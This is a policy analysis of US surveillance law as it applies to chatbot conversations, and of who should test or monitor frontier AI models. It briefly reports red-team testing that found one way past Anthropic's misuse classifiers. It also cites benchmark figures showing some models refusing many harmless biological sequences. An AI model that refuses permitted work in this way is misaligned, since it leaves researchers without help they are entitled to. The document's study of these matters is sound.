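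CISA can issue subpoenas only to identify the owners of critical infrastructure systems with security flaws, and the law excludes home computers and personal phones. Companies voluntarily provide most of CISA's information. A 2015 law protected them from lawsuits when they shared technical signs of an attack, but required them to remove unrelated personal details. Congress let that law lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it only briefly, so it may no longer be in force.

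CAISI cannot compel developers or investigate their customers. But it is part of the Commerce Department, whose export enforcement branch can subpoena records. A developer that voluntarily gives CAISI a model is therefore dealing with a department that has other ways to make demands on it, as the directive on Fable 5 showed.

| Body | U.S. persons at home | Power to compel | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
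| CIA | Foreign intelligence only; no collection aimed at domestic activities | None | Congressional intelligence committees |
| NSA | As targets only with a court order; otherwise incidentally | Through FISA orders and remaining Section 702 directives | Surveillance court for most collection in the country; the committees |
| Other military intelligence | Categories in procedures the attorney general approves | No general power | Congressional committees |
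| Armed forces | No police work without express authority; may pass on information | None | Courts, when someone sues |
| FBI | Yes, for an authorised purpose | Warrants, subpoenas, FISA orders, national security letters | Courts; Justice Department's inspector general |
| DHS intelligence office | Openly or from public sources | None, though sister agencies have subpoenas | Department's inspector general; the committees |
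| CISA | Mainly technical data from companies | Narrow subpoena to find owners of vulnerable systems | Department's inspector general; homeland security committees |
| CAISI | No surveillance role | None, though Commerce's export-control branch has subpoenas | Department's inspector general; Congress |

All of these bodies are also subject to the Privacy Act, which restricts federal records on how people exercise First Amendment rights. Its exception for authorised law enforcement could cover much of the record-keeping on protesters that the act might seem to forbid.

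### What the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. When officials search for evidence of a crime, they normally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause and for a particular place or thing.

In the *Keith* case of 1972, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that wiretaps on domestic groups require warrants. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that "domestic security" was so vague that a government could easily use it against dissenters. He also suggested that Congress might set looser standards for domestic intelligence than for ordinary crime. Congress wrote special rules for foreign powers and their agents in FISA, but never did so for domestic groups. The surveillance appeals court later held that surveillance of foreign powers or their agents abroad needs no warrant, and the government relies on that exception.

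*Keith* concerned listening to calls. The Supreme Court treated company records differently in two rulings from the 1970s, on cheques and dialled telephone numbers. It held that people who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that it will reach the government. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Taken literally, it would leave almost everything on a company's servers without constitutional protection, including every chatbot conversation.

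*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained the phone-mast records of a robbery suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they reveal so much about a person's life and people don't really choose to create them. It left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

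The Supreme Court answered that question on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a credit union robbery in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which they use to find out from a company who was near a place at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymous data on phones within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. The police then picked some phones and received two hours of movements for each, including those outside the area. Finally, Google identified three users, including Okello Chatrie.

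The Court held, by six votes to three, that getting the data was a search however short the period. The government had argued that two hours of data reveal little and that users choose to switch on Google's Location History. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that officials who can pick any two hours from a complete record have the whole record at their disposal. She also rejected the argument about choice, partly because Google told Android users that their devices would not work properly without the setting. She reasoned that using a phone in the ordinary way does not amount to sharing private information that a company may then pass freely to the government.

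Under the ruling, the government needs a warrant to compel a company to produce location history, unless an emergency or another recognised exception applies. The Court sent the question of whether a geofence warrant can be valid back to the appeals court. In 2024, another appeals court had already ruled that such warrants are general searches, which the Fourth Amendment forbids.

### Buying what a warrant would protect

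Agencies that buy data from brokers argue that *Carpenter* does not apply, because the case concerned records that the government forced a company to produce. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for purchases. It added that its staff needed special permission to search the American part of its phone-location data, and had received that permission five times in two and a half years.

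Such purchases can be very large. A Just Security article by a critic at the Brennan Center cites reports that Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several branches of the military bought access to a database that grows by over 100 billion internet records a day.

The government's best argument for buying data is that the Fourth Amendment restrains officials, not private sellers, so a willing sale involves no search. *Chatrie* undermines a different justification, that people gave up their privacy when they gave an app their data. The Court did not rule on purchases, and both sides will probably cite its opinion until some court does. It is hard to see why the record of a visit to a psychiatrist should lose its privacy protection because police bought it instead of demanding it, but a court may well prefer to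 leave that problem to Congress.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), testimony for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that the House passed the bill in 2024 by 219 votes to 199. The Senate never took it up, and similar bills are pending.

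For now, the main rules are the agencies' own. A 2024 policy framework for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercially available information, but does not explicitly classify location data as sensitive. The agency that wants a dataset decides whether it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal details or shows their pattern of life over a long period, and therefore how carefully it must treat the data.

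Language models make bought data more useful. Older software joined datasets through a shared name or phone number, while a model can often recognise a writer from style and subject matter. In Guariglia's example, a model infers which mosque someone attends from the websites they visit, the posts they like and where their phone is during prayers. Each record might be harmless alone, and no law clearly classifies combining them as a search.

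### Collection abroad

Order 12333 permits bulk collection overseas, with no particular target, and no court supervises it. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, by the same critic, describes the SOMALGET programme, in which the NSA recorded nearly every mobile call in the Bahamas, including calls made by Americans on holiday there, and kept the recordings for 30 days.

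The government says Congress chose this arrangement. FISA's definition of electronic surveillance mostly covers interception inside the United States, or interception aimed at a particular person there. The Supreme Court has also held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners' property abroad. The agencies add that they follow procedures approved by the attorney general and that Congress's intelligence committees oversee them. These points are legally correct, but Congress set the boundary in 1978, when a call between two Americans rarely left the country. An American company may now keep copies of the same file in Oregon and Ireland.

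In 2013, leaked documents showed that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data as it moved between Google's and Yahoo's data centres overseas. The NSA denied that the copying gave it vast quantities of Americans' data. Both companies began encrypting those links, which probably protected their users more than any later change in the law.

The FBI must follow court-approved rules when it looks for Americans in Section 702 data, but for data collected under Order 12333 it needs only a "valid purpose" and general compliance with the law. AI weakens both sets of rules because they depend on an analyst typing a name or address that the system can log. If an analyst asked a language model who is organising a protest, the model could find an American from the meaning of the messages, without anyone entering a search term that identifies that person. Such searches would probably go uncounted,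 as those made with the FBI's filter tool did.

### When officials allege a foreign link

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on September 25, 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. It directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate political violence and those who fund or organise it. One clause covers non-governmental organisations and American citizens living abroad or with "close ties to foreign governments, agents, citizens, foundations, or influence networks" that are breaking the law on foreign agents or laundering money to support domestic terrorism.

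That clause is ambiguous about who must be breaking the law. If it means the organisations and citizens, investigators need to suspect them of a crime. If it means only the foreign contacts, a close tie might be enough, and millions of Americans are married to foreign citizens. The memorandum also lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common threads in the violence, and all three are lawful opinions.

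The government presents the memorandum as a response to real attacks, including two attempts on Trump's life and a shooting at an ICE building in Dallas. It requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law", and critics accept that it creates no new legal powers. But Jindia and Benavidez (2026), in *Enemies of the State*, a report for the advocacy group Free Press, object that it coordinates existing powers against dissent and has no guardrails. Prosecutors still have to prove a crime that Congress defined, so Techdirt's *Trump Admin’s Campaign Against ‘Radical Left Terrorism’* (2026) overstates the memorandum's role in calling it the legal engine behind a wave of terrorism prosecutions.

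FISA also requires probable cause for an order against an American. That cannot rest solely on protected speech, and a grant from a foreign foundation would not be enough. But many steps do not need a judge. The FBI can open an assessment, search Section 702 data if it expects to find foreign intelligence, and buy records. The memorandum directs the Treasury to trace funding and the tax authority to refer organisations for prosecution.

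The administration has also designated foreign groups, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe, as terrorist organisations. An American group's contact with one of them could then count as a foreign connection. A campaign against data centres might come under scrutiny this way if it received money or advice from Europe. The Justice Department has warned that demonstrators could have to register as foreign agents, which makes such scrutiny more likely.

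### Conversations with chatbots

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs when communications and cloud companies may disclose their customers' data. Congress passed it partly because it feared that the Constitution would not protect records on someone else's computer. Its application to AI developers looks like this:

| What officials want | What they need | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
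| An account's name, payment details, login times and internet addresses | A subpoena, often without a judge | Settled if the act covers the developer |
| A known user's conversations | A warrant | Usual practice; few rulings |
| Every user who typed a certain phrase | A warrant, if one can be valid | Contested |
| Conversations in an emergency | No order; the developer may volunteer them | Clear, though the developer judges the emergency |
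| Conversations of a foreign target abroad | A Section 702 directive while the existing approval lasts, then usually an individual order | Probable; no known ruling on a chatbot |
| Copies in a broker's hands | Payment | Contested |

The act covers services that carry communications and services that store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI developers fall within it and that prompts and replies are both "contents", the category with the most protection. Courts have for years treated search queries and web forms as contents, even though the recipient is also a machine. This reading seems right, but it isn't settled law. If a court rejected it, neither the act's limits on disclosure nor its rules for officials would apply, and users would have to rely on the Constitution and the company's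 promises.

Government practice supports Pfefferkorn so far. In September 2025, federal investigators looking for the administrator of a child abuse website obtained a warrant to OpenAI. The suspect had told an undercover agent about some unrelated exchanges with ChatGPT, including a prompt asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant identified the account by that prompt and the reply, and required OpenAI to hand over the user's name, login history and internet addresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The application cited the act, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form. The FBI also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts from xAI, whose policy mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants. OpenAI, by contrast,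 requires a warrant or its equivalent for content.

The Congressional Research Service found in May 2026 that no federal court appeared to have decided whether people have a constitutional right to privacy in their chatbot histories. *Chatrie*, decided a month later, did not mention AI. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) note that the ruling likened Location History to a personal journal, and to the emails and documents that people regard as their own even when Google stores them. They concede that the ruling concerns location. For content, they rely on *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant for emails stored with a provider, even where the 1986 act requires less.

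Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government in *Chatrie*. He accepted that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their "online virtual private lockers", but argued that Chatrie probably lacked the necessary control over his location records. A user writes a chatbot conversation, can reopen it and can usually delete it, so it looks more like the contents of a locker. If so, even judges who dislike *Carpenter* are likely to uphold a warrant requirement for chats.

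Officials still have plenty of access when they need a warrant. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a securities fraud defendant named Kim. Kim said the records would expose his defence strategy, and the judge left him free to claim privilege over particular items later. Another Manhattan judge, Jed Rakoff, had ruled in February that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Neither ruling decided whether officials could have obtained the records without a warrant.

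Searches for unknown users are more troubling. The Maine warrant sought a single person, but a company that can find one account from a prompt can presumably list everyone who typed something similar. Officials could request a list of people who had asked a chatbot about a protest. OpenAI's policy requires a demand to identify the account unambiguously, which should exclude such lists, but the policy does not bind courts. Colorado's supreme court held in 2023 that a warrant for people's search histories needs "scrupulous exactitude" because it touches on free expression, and prompts usually reveal more than search terms do.

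A developer's engineering choices may limit what agencies can obtain before the law does. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it began keeping Location History on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. A developer that kept fewer conversations would have less to hand over, but it would also find misuse harder to investigate, and courts can order it to keep data. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. The court later scaled the order back, but the chats already preserved remained available as evidence.

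### What developers may hand over unasked

The 1986 act generally forbids a covered company to disclose the contents of its customers' communications. A company may do so if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It may also disclose with the user's consent, or as necessary to protect its own rights or property, which probably covers a developer that reports hackers who abuse its service. Another exception covers evidence of a crime that the company came across inadvertently, but that would be hard to claim for a conversation that a developer's safety software was designed to find.

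The emergency rule permits disclosure but does not require it. It fits fairly well with the threshold OpenAI used before Tumbler Ridge, which was an imminent and credible risk. A lower threshold is harder to fit within the rule. If staff refer an American who has described violence but shows no sign of acting soon, the company would have to argue that the emergency could not wait or that the user consented through the terms of service. Federal law does impose one firm duty, to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house.

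Records that do not reveal content have less protection. A developer may not voluntarily give them to the government outside the listed exceptions, but the act lets it give them to private parties. A broker could then resell them. The act may also not cover other companies that see the conversations. The owner of a browser extension that copies what people type into a chatbot is probably not a communications provider, and might sell the content of those messages.

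The Fourth Amendment limits only the government and those acting for it, so it does not apply to a developer that scans conversations for its own reasons. If officials told the developer what to look for, a court could treat the company as their agent, and evidence from the scan might then require a warrant. Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software flagged but no employee opened. The federal appeals court in California requires one, while others have allowed police to open files without one when software matched them to known illegal images. Police would have a weaker argument for opening a flagged conversation without a warrant than for opening a matched image, because the software only estimates what the conversation means.

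### Whether the NSA can see the logs

No law gives the NSA a general right to see developers' logs. The executive order of June 2026 covers models and not users, and the NSA has no subpoena power of its own. It could still reach particular conversations in several ways:

- **A FISA order.** An individual order from the surveillance court can make a company assist, even when the target is an American.
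- **Section 702.** Its definition of a service provider is broad enough to include most AI developers. Existing directives still bind companies, but it is less clear whether the government could serve a first one on a company now, because the transitional rules speak of directives already issued.
- **Collection overseas.** Order 12333 might reach conversations stored or in transit abroad, if the NSA could get past the encryption.
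- **Sharing.** The FBI can pass on some of what it obtains, and attack data that companies give CISA can reach the Defense Department.

Section 702 would work differently on a chatbot than on email. If the NSA targets the broker in Dubai, it gets his emails with the accountant in Ohio, but a conversation with a chatbot has only one human party, which seems to mean less incidental collection. However, people paste other people's messages into chatbots, and an AI agent that handles the broker's inbox would have the accountant's emails in its logs. Americans who use a foreign internet address to reach a chatbot may also look like foreigners, and the rules that would protect them apply only once somebody realises they are American.

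## Measuring errors and effects before use on a home population

A lawful monitoring tool can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. This is likely when officials take a tool that worked on a short list of foreign suspects and run it on everyone at home, because nearly everyone at home is harmless. They should first estimate how many harmless people the tool would flag, and how many others would change what they write because they know about the tool.

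### The same detector on two populations

A hypothetical detector catches 95% of hostile users and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, wrongly flagging one harmless person in a thousand. Analysts first run it on 10,000 foreign accounts they already had some reason to suspect. If 100 of these are hostile, the detector flags 95 of them and about 10 harmless accounts, so about 91% of its flags are right.

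The agency then runs the detector on 100 million domestic users, of whom 1,000 are hostile. It flags 950 of those and about 100,000 harmless people. Fewer than 1% of its flags are right, although the detector is exactly as accurate as before. The formula is:

share of flags that are right = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *s* is the share of hostile users the detector catches, *f* is its false positive rate and *p* is the base rate, the share of people checked who are hostile. Only *p* differs between the two cases, at 1 in 100 for the foreign accounts and 1 in 100,000 for the domestic users. Analysts had already narrowed down the foreign accounts by choosing which ones to check before the detector ran.

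Catching more hostile users would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 1,000, about 99% of the people it flagged would still not be hostile. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for just half of the domestic flags to be right.

The example also understates the likely number of false positives, because it assumes that the false positive rate stays the same at home, where many more people sincerely hold the opinions that foreign propaganda promotes.

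### What human review changes

The usual answer is to have a person check each flag before anyone acts on it. Suppose the reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged hostile users and wrongly confirm 5% of the flagged harmless ones. That leaves 855 hostile users and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 15% of the confirmed flags are correct. This is a large improvement, but an agency that passed every confirmed case to the police would still send them almost six harmless people for each hostile one.

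The labour is affordable, since at ten minutes a flag the reviewers need about 17,000 hours, or nine or ten people working full time for a year. The loss of privacy is harder to justify, because strangers would read the conversations of 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Hiding the users' names would help a little, although language models can often work out who wrote a text. Flags can also stay on record for years. One chatbot service may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety software gave them for seven, according to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

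Reviewers may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Just Security warns that language models sound confident and well reasoned even when their evidence is weak, and that studies of automation bias suggest analysts may believe them too readily. If reviewers confirmed every flagged user who was hostile but also half of those who were harmless, fewer than 2% of the confirmed flags would be correct.

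| Group | Hostile people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pre-selected foreign accounts | 95 of 100 | About 10 | 91% |
| 100 million domestic users | 950 of 1,000 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| The same users after careful review | 855 | About 5,000 | 15% |
| The same users when reviewers defer to the software | 950 | About 50,000 | 1.9% |

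Reviewers can also err in the other direction. They see about 105 false flags for every real one, and after dismissing hundreds they may dismiss a real one too. An agency can test for both errors by mixing in cases whose answers it knows, and by having some reviewers read conversations without knowing whether the software flagged them.

### Published figures

A false positive rate of 0.1% is realistic for at least one kind of misuse detection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A first check covers every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a second classifier that uses more compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version.

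These figures count all flags, right and wrong, so even if every flag was a mistake, the false positive rate could not be much above 0.05%.

The rate is per query, however, and people send many queries. If mistakes were random, someone who sent 1,000 queries a year would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, mistakes probably cluster on people whose work resembles what the software looks for. Cunningham and colleagues found that their first check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the conventional classifiers did. Occasionally getting no answer does a chemist little harm, but the same rate would be much harder to accept if each flag led to a report to the authorities.

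Error rates also change with the people or material tested. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which AI models had to screen biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to deal with 37.6% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of them, but it also refused none of the toxins. These are not strictly false positive rates, because a refusal isn't a finding that a sequence is dangerous. They still show that an average over ordinary traffic is a poor guide to what a biologist would experience.

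In immigration enforcement, the government has published much less about errors. The State Department announced in March 2025 that it would use AI to help revoke the visas of foreigners who "appear to support" Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. According to Freedom House's *Trump's Immigration Crackdown Is Built on AI Surveillance*, the government altered or revoked the status of more than 1,500 students in about three months, often with little explanation, and restored many of them after court challenges. Those reversals do not show the software's error rate, because it is unclear how many cases began with an AI flag, and the government may have restored students' status for legal reasons. The government also planned to collect the social media identifiers of more than 33 million people. If a tool with a false positive rate of 0.1% screened all of them, it would wrongly flag about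 33,000.

Face recognition has a similar problem, because a search compares one photograph with every image in a database. If Mobile Fortify, the immigration officers' app, wrongly matched one pair of different faces in ten million, a single search of its 1.2 billion images would bring up about 120 strangers. The operator can require a closer match, but the app will then miss more of the people it should find. In one-to-one tests that NIST published in 2019, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

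### Predictions that nobody can check

Experts can read a chatbot's answer about a weapon and mostly agree on whether it was dangerous. There is no such check for a prediction that a person will attack someone. If software flags a man who never attacks anyone, the flag may have been wrong, or something may have stopped him. If it misses a woman who does attack, it may have failed, or the attack may have been unforeseeable. Just Security concludes that such predictions have no fully observed "ground truth", meaning known correct answers to test them against. An operator could therefore never properly measure the 95% and 0.1% in the example above for a tool that predicts violence.

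Arrests are a poor measure of whether a prediction was correct. In October 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman over alleged threats against a sheriff's office in her conversations with Claude. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's safety systems flagged the conversations and a person reviewed them before the police became involved (Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026)). Anthropic had not confirmed the case. The arrest shows that the reviewer and the police took her words seriously, and they may have been right to, but it doesn't show that she would have hurt anyone. If an operator counts arrests as correct predictions, its software will seem more accurate whenever the police trust it more and make more arrests, even if its predictions are no better.

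Developers publish little that would help measure errors in their monitoring. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that they disclosed almost nothing about the criteria, numbers and error rates of their referrals to the police. OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, which suggests heavy filtering. But OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the public cannot tell how many referrals concerned a real danger, or how many conversations its staff read to find them.

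An operator can still measure some things in advance by running the tool on domestic data, without acting on the results, and having people check what it flags. The sample has to be large, because a tool that wrongly flags none of *n* harmless conversations could still have a false positive rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless conversations with no false flags.

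Measuring how many hostile users a tool misses is harder, because a random sample of 100,000 people from the example would contain only about one, so testers have to pose as hostile users. In Anthropic's trials, testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,700 hours and found one serious way past the system. That is a good result, but the testers were working for a bounty. Real adversaries keep adapting after the test ends, while harmless users have no reason to learn how to avoid a false flag.

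### Whether people censor themselves

Monitoring can also affect people it never flags. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activity because they fear the consequences if someone is watching.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), the best-known measurement, compares Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Snowden's leaks revealed the NSA's online surveillance. It tracks monthly views of 48 articles on subjects from a DHS list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb", over 32 months, with 81 million views in all. Views immediately dropped by more than 30%. Two wars in Gaza distorted that figure by sending huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and the monthly trend changed from rising to falling.

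English Wikipedia lost about 15% of its views that month, so only about ten percentage points of the drop seem specific to the terrorism articles. Articles on infrastructure, which nobody should worry about reading, lost about 2%. Articles on domestic security agencies lost 19% in one version of the analysis and 7% in another, though neither drop was statistically significant. The lasting decline appears only when the analysis leaves out the Hamas article. Leaving it out is reasonable, but a result that depends on that choice shouldn't be treated as certain, and the immediate drop is the stronger finding.

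Penney also could not tell whether readers had gone to other websites, which countries they were in, or whether the effect lasted beyond August 2014.

Penney hoped such evidence would help people sue despite *Laird v. Tatum*, the 1972 ruling on the Army's files. It may help, but it shows only a fall in total views, and a court would still want to know which readers stayed away.

A newer experiment gives better evidence about cause. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks in 2023. Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, and a random 70% of the prompts mentioned data collection. After the prompts that mentioned it, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching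 for information fell by 13%, and the odds that they would disclose something personal fell by 23%.

These effects are small, and people who happened to receive more prompts about data collection were not consistently less comfortable overall. The prompts barely raised participants' sense that someone was watching them, which was already high. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a reminder, and the effect of living under surveillance could be larger or smaller.

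Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested a reminder of government surveillance on 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. The reminder cut the share of sensitive questions they answered by 3.3 percentage points. The effect was 6.1 points among regular users of foreign media and 0.9 among everyone else. Assuring people that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference. People there have good reason to doubt such assurances, so the result may not carry over to a democracy. But it suggests that a published safeguard may not restore people's confidence.

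The evidence on chatbots is thinner. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT. They found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. This shows that worry does not stop people from using chatbots, but it does not show what they leave out. In a small study from 2026, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, seven participants said that a panel showing them their own disclosures had made them more cautious. One had started removing or faking personal details. Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality makes users censor themselves. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured what people stopped asking after they learned that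 a company might call the police.

A developer could test whether monitoring deters lawful use of its service, as Penney did for Wikipedia. It would count conversations on lawful but sensitive subjects, such as depression or protest, before and after a public change like OpenAI's new referral rules of February 2026. It would then compare the trend with that for conversations about cooking or travel. This needs only monthly totals, so nobody would have to read the conversations again.

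## Choosing who should operate the monitoring

The choice of operator matters even if every candidate would run the same software, because how much a mistaken flag hurts someone depends on who acts on it. A crime novelist may lose her account if a developer wrongly flags her, or get a visit from agents if the FBI does. The operator also decides how many mistakes to accept and whether to publish them.

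A body that suits one monitoring job may be a bad choice for another, so one body need not do them all. The table compares the main candidates on six criteria. "Secrets" means classified knowledge, such as what the government knows about foreign hackers, and the last column covers how easily the operator could use its tools or data for other purposes.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Secrets | Power over people at home | Outside review | Conflict of interest | Other ends |
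|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Highest on their own models | Few | Can close accounts and call the police | Very little | Sales and reputation | Easy; they hold the conversations |
| Cloud companies | High on compute | Few | Can refuse service | Very little | Income from the customers they check | Moderate; they hold names and payments |
| CAISI | High, but few staff | Some | None | Congress, inspector general | Its department promotes U.S. business | Hard while it sees only models |
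| NSA | Highest on hacking | Most | No arrests; can intercept under FISA | Mostly in secret | Uses the models it judges | Hard with models, easy with logs |
| Auditors | Varies | Few without clearances | None | Depends on licensing | The audited company usually pays | Depends on access to logs |
| State regulators | Limited | Few | State police and prosecutors | State courts and legislators | State politics and local industry | Hard with incident reports |

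### Testing models: the NSA or CAISI

In May 2026 the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test new models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. The June executive order mostly settled the matter in the NSA's favour by letting its director decide which models count as covered frontier models.

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so it knows what a skilled attacker needs. A civilian tester may see that a model can find a certain kind of software flaw without knowing that a hostile government is looking for the same kind. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models, though he also wanted a role for Commerce. A secret test is also harder to cheat. Hickok (2026), who opposes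 the arrangement, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office (GAO) no role, and leaves journalists unable to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. By contrast, courts and independent experts can eventually examine the records of drug approvals and vehicle safety rules. The comparison is fair for the criteria but less so for the results, because a full account of how a model broke into a hospital's network would help the next attacker. The NSA could still publish which models it tested and whether they crossed the threshold.

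The NSA's record with watch lists and phone records matters less for testing models than for monitoring their use, because testing does not involve looking anyone up. Its conflict of interest is a bigger problem. The agency already uses a commercial model to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, so it has a use for the ability it is supposed to judge. It might, for instance, want a model that is unusually good at hacking kept from others for longer than public safety requires.

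Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require developers to give the NSA access to their models, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. With the weights, the NSA could run its own copy long after testing ended, for any purpose the law did not forbid.

The bill divides the work better than the executive order. A board inside NIST, with members from several agencies and from outside government, would develop a way to identify dangerous abilities. NIST would register the models and report violations to the attorney general, and following the NSA's security advice would be voluntary. The NSA would therefore run tests without making the final judgment about the results.

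CAISI has the opposite strengths. It is civilian, has no police role and was set up to work in public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But it has only about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan, and no statute sets out its duties. Developers and other agencies are free to ignore its findings.

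CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down part of its website about CAISI's testing agreements, and in June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's Fable 5 model days before the department cut off foreigners' access to it, but the findings seem to have had little influence on that decision. The main reason to prefer CAISI is its openness, which an administration can easily take away.

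Congress could make this harder by writing the centre's duties into law, as the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would. That bill would raise CAISI's funding only to $20 million, because House rules prevented a larger increase. Another bill, described by the office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the centre track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own. Some members have also discussed moving CAISI to another department, since Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome bad news about an American product. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security work. A move to the Pentagon would end the centre's civilian status, its clearest advantage over the NSA.

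CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, may be a weaker compromise than it seems. The administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Brennan Center also doubts that the Treasury, which shares the benchmarking job, has the expertise to lead it.

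### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has tried something in between. Its AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry and, like CAISI, has no regulatory powers. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Developers choose what goes into those documents, so they may exaggerate the difference between the two institutes' work. Still, the comparison suggests that money and staff can matter more than legal powers, at least while developers willingly share their models.

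The institute has close links with British intelligence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. In September 2025 GCHQ's former chief AI officer became the institute's interim director.

Supporters can say that the institute draws on GCHQ's expertise without giving GCHQ the job. The risk is that a civilian body may take its priorities from the intelligence service its leaders came from. There is no public evidence that the institute has passed information about people to GCHQ, and it has little to pass on because its work is testing models. But the same ministry also took over the Counter Disinformation Unit, which had logged lawful criticism of the government. If the institute began to examine what users do with models, the ministry would already have a team interested in the results.

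Part of the institute's influence comes from its access to the prime minister, whom its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises on AI. Similar access to the president would not necessarily help CAISI, whose troubles came largely from the White House.

### Auditors and who pays them

Independent auditors cannot arrest anyone, do not gather information for intelligence agencies and do not answer to a minister. Demand for them is growing. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

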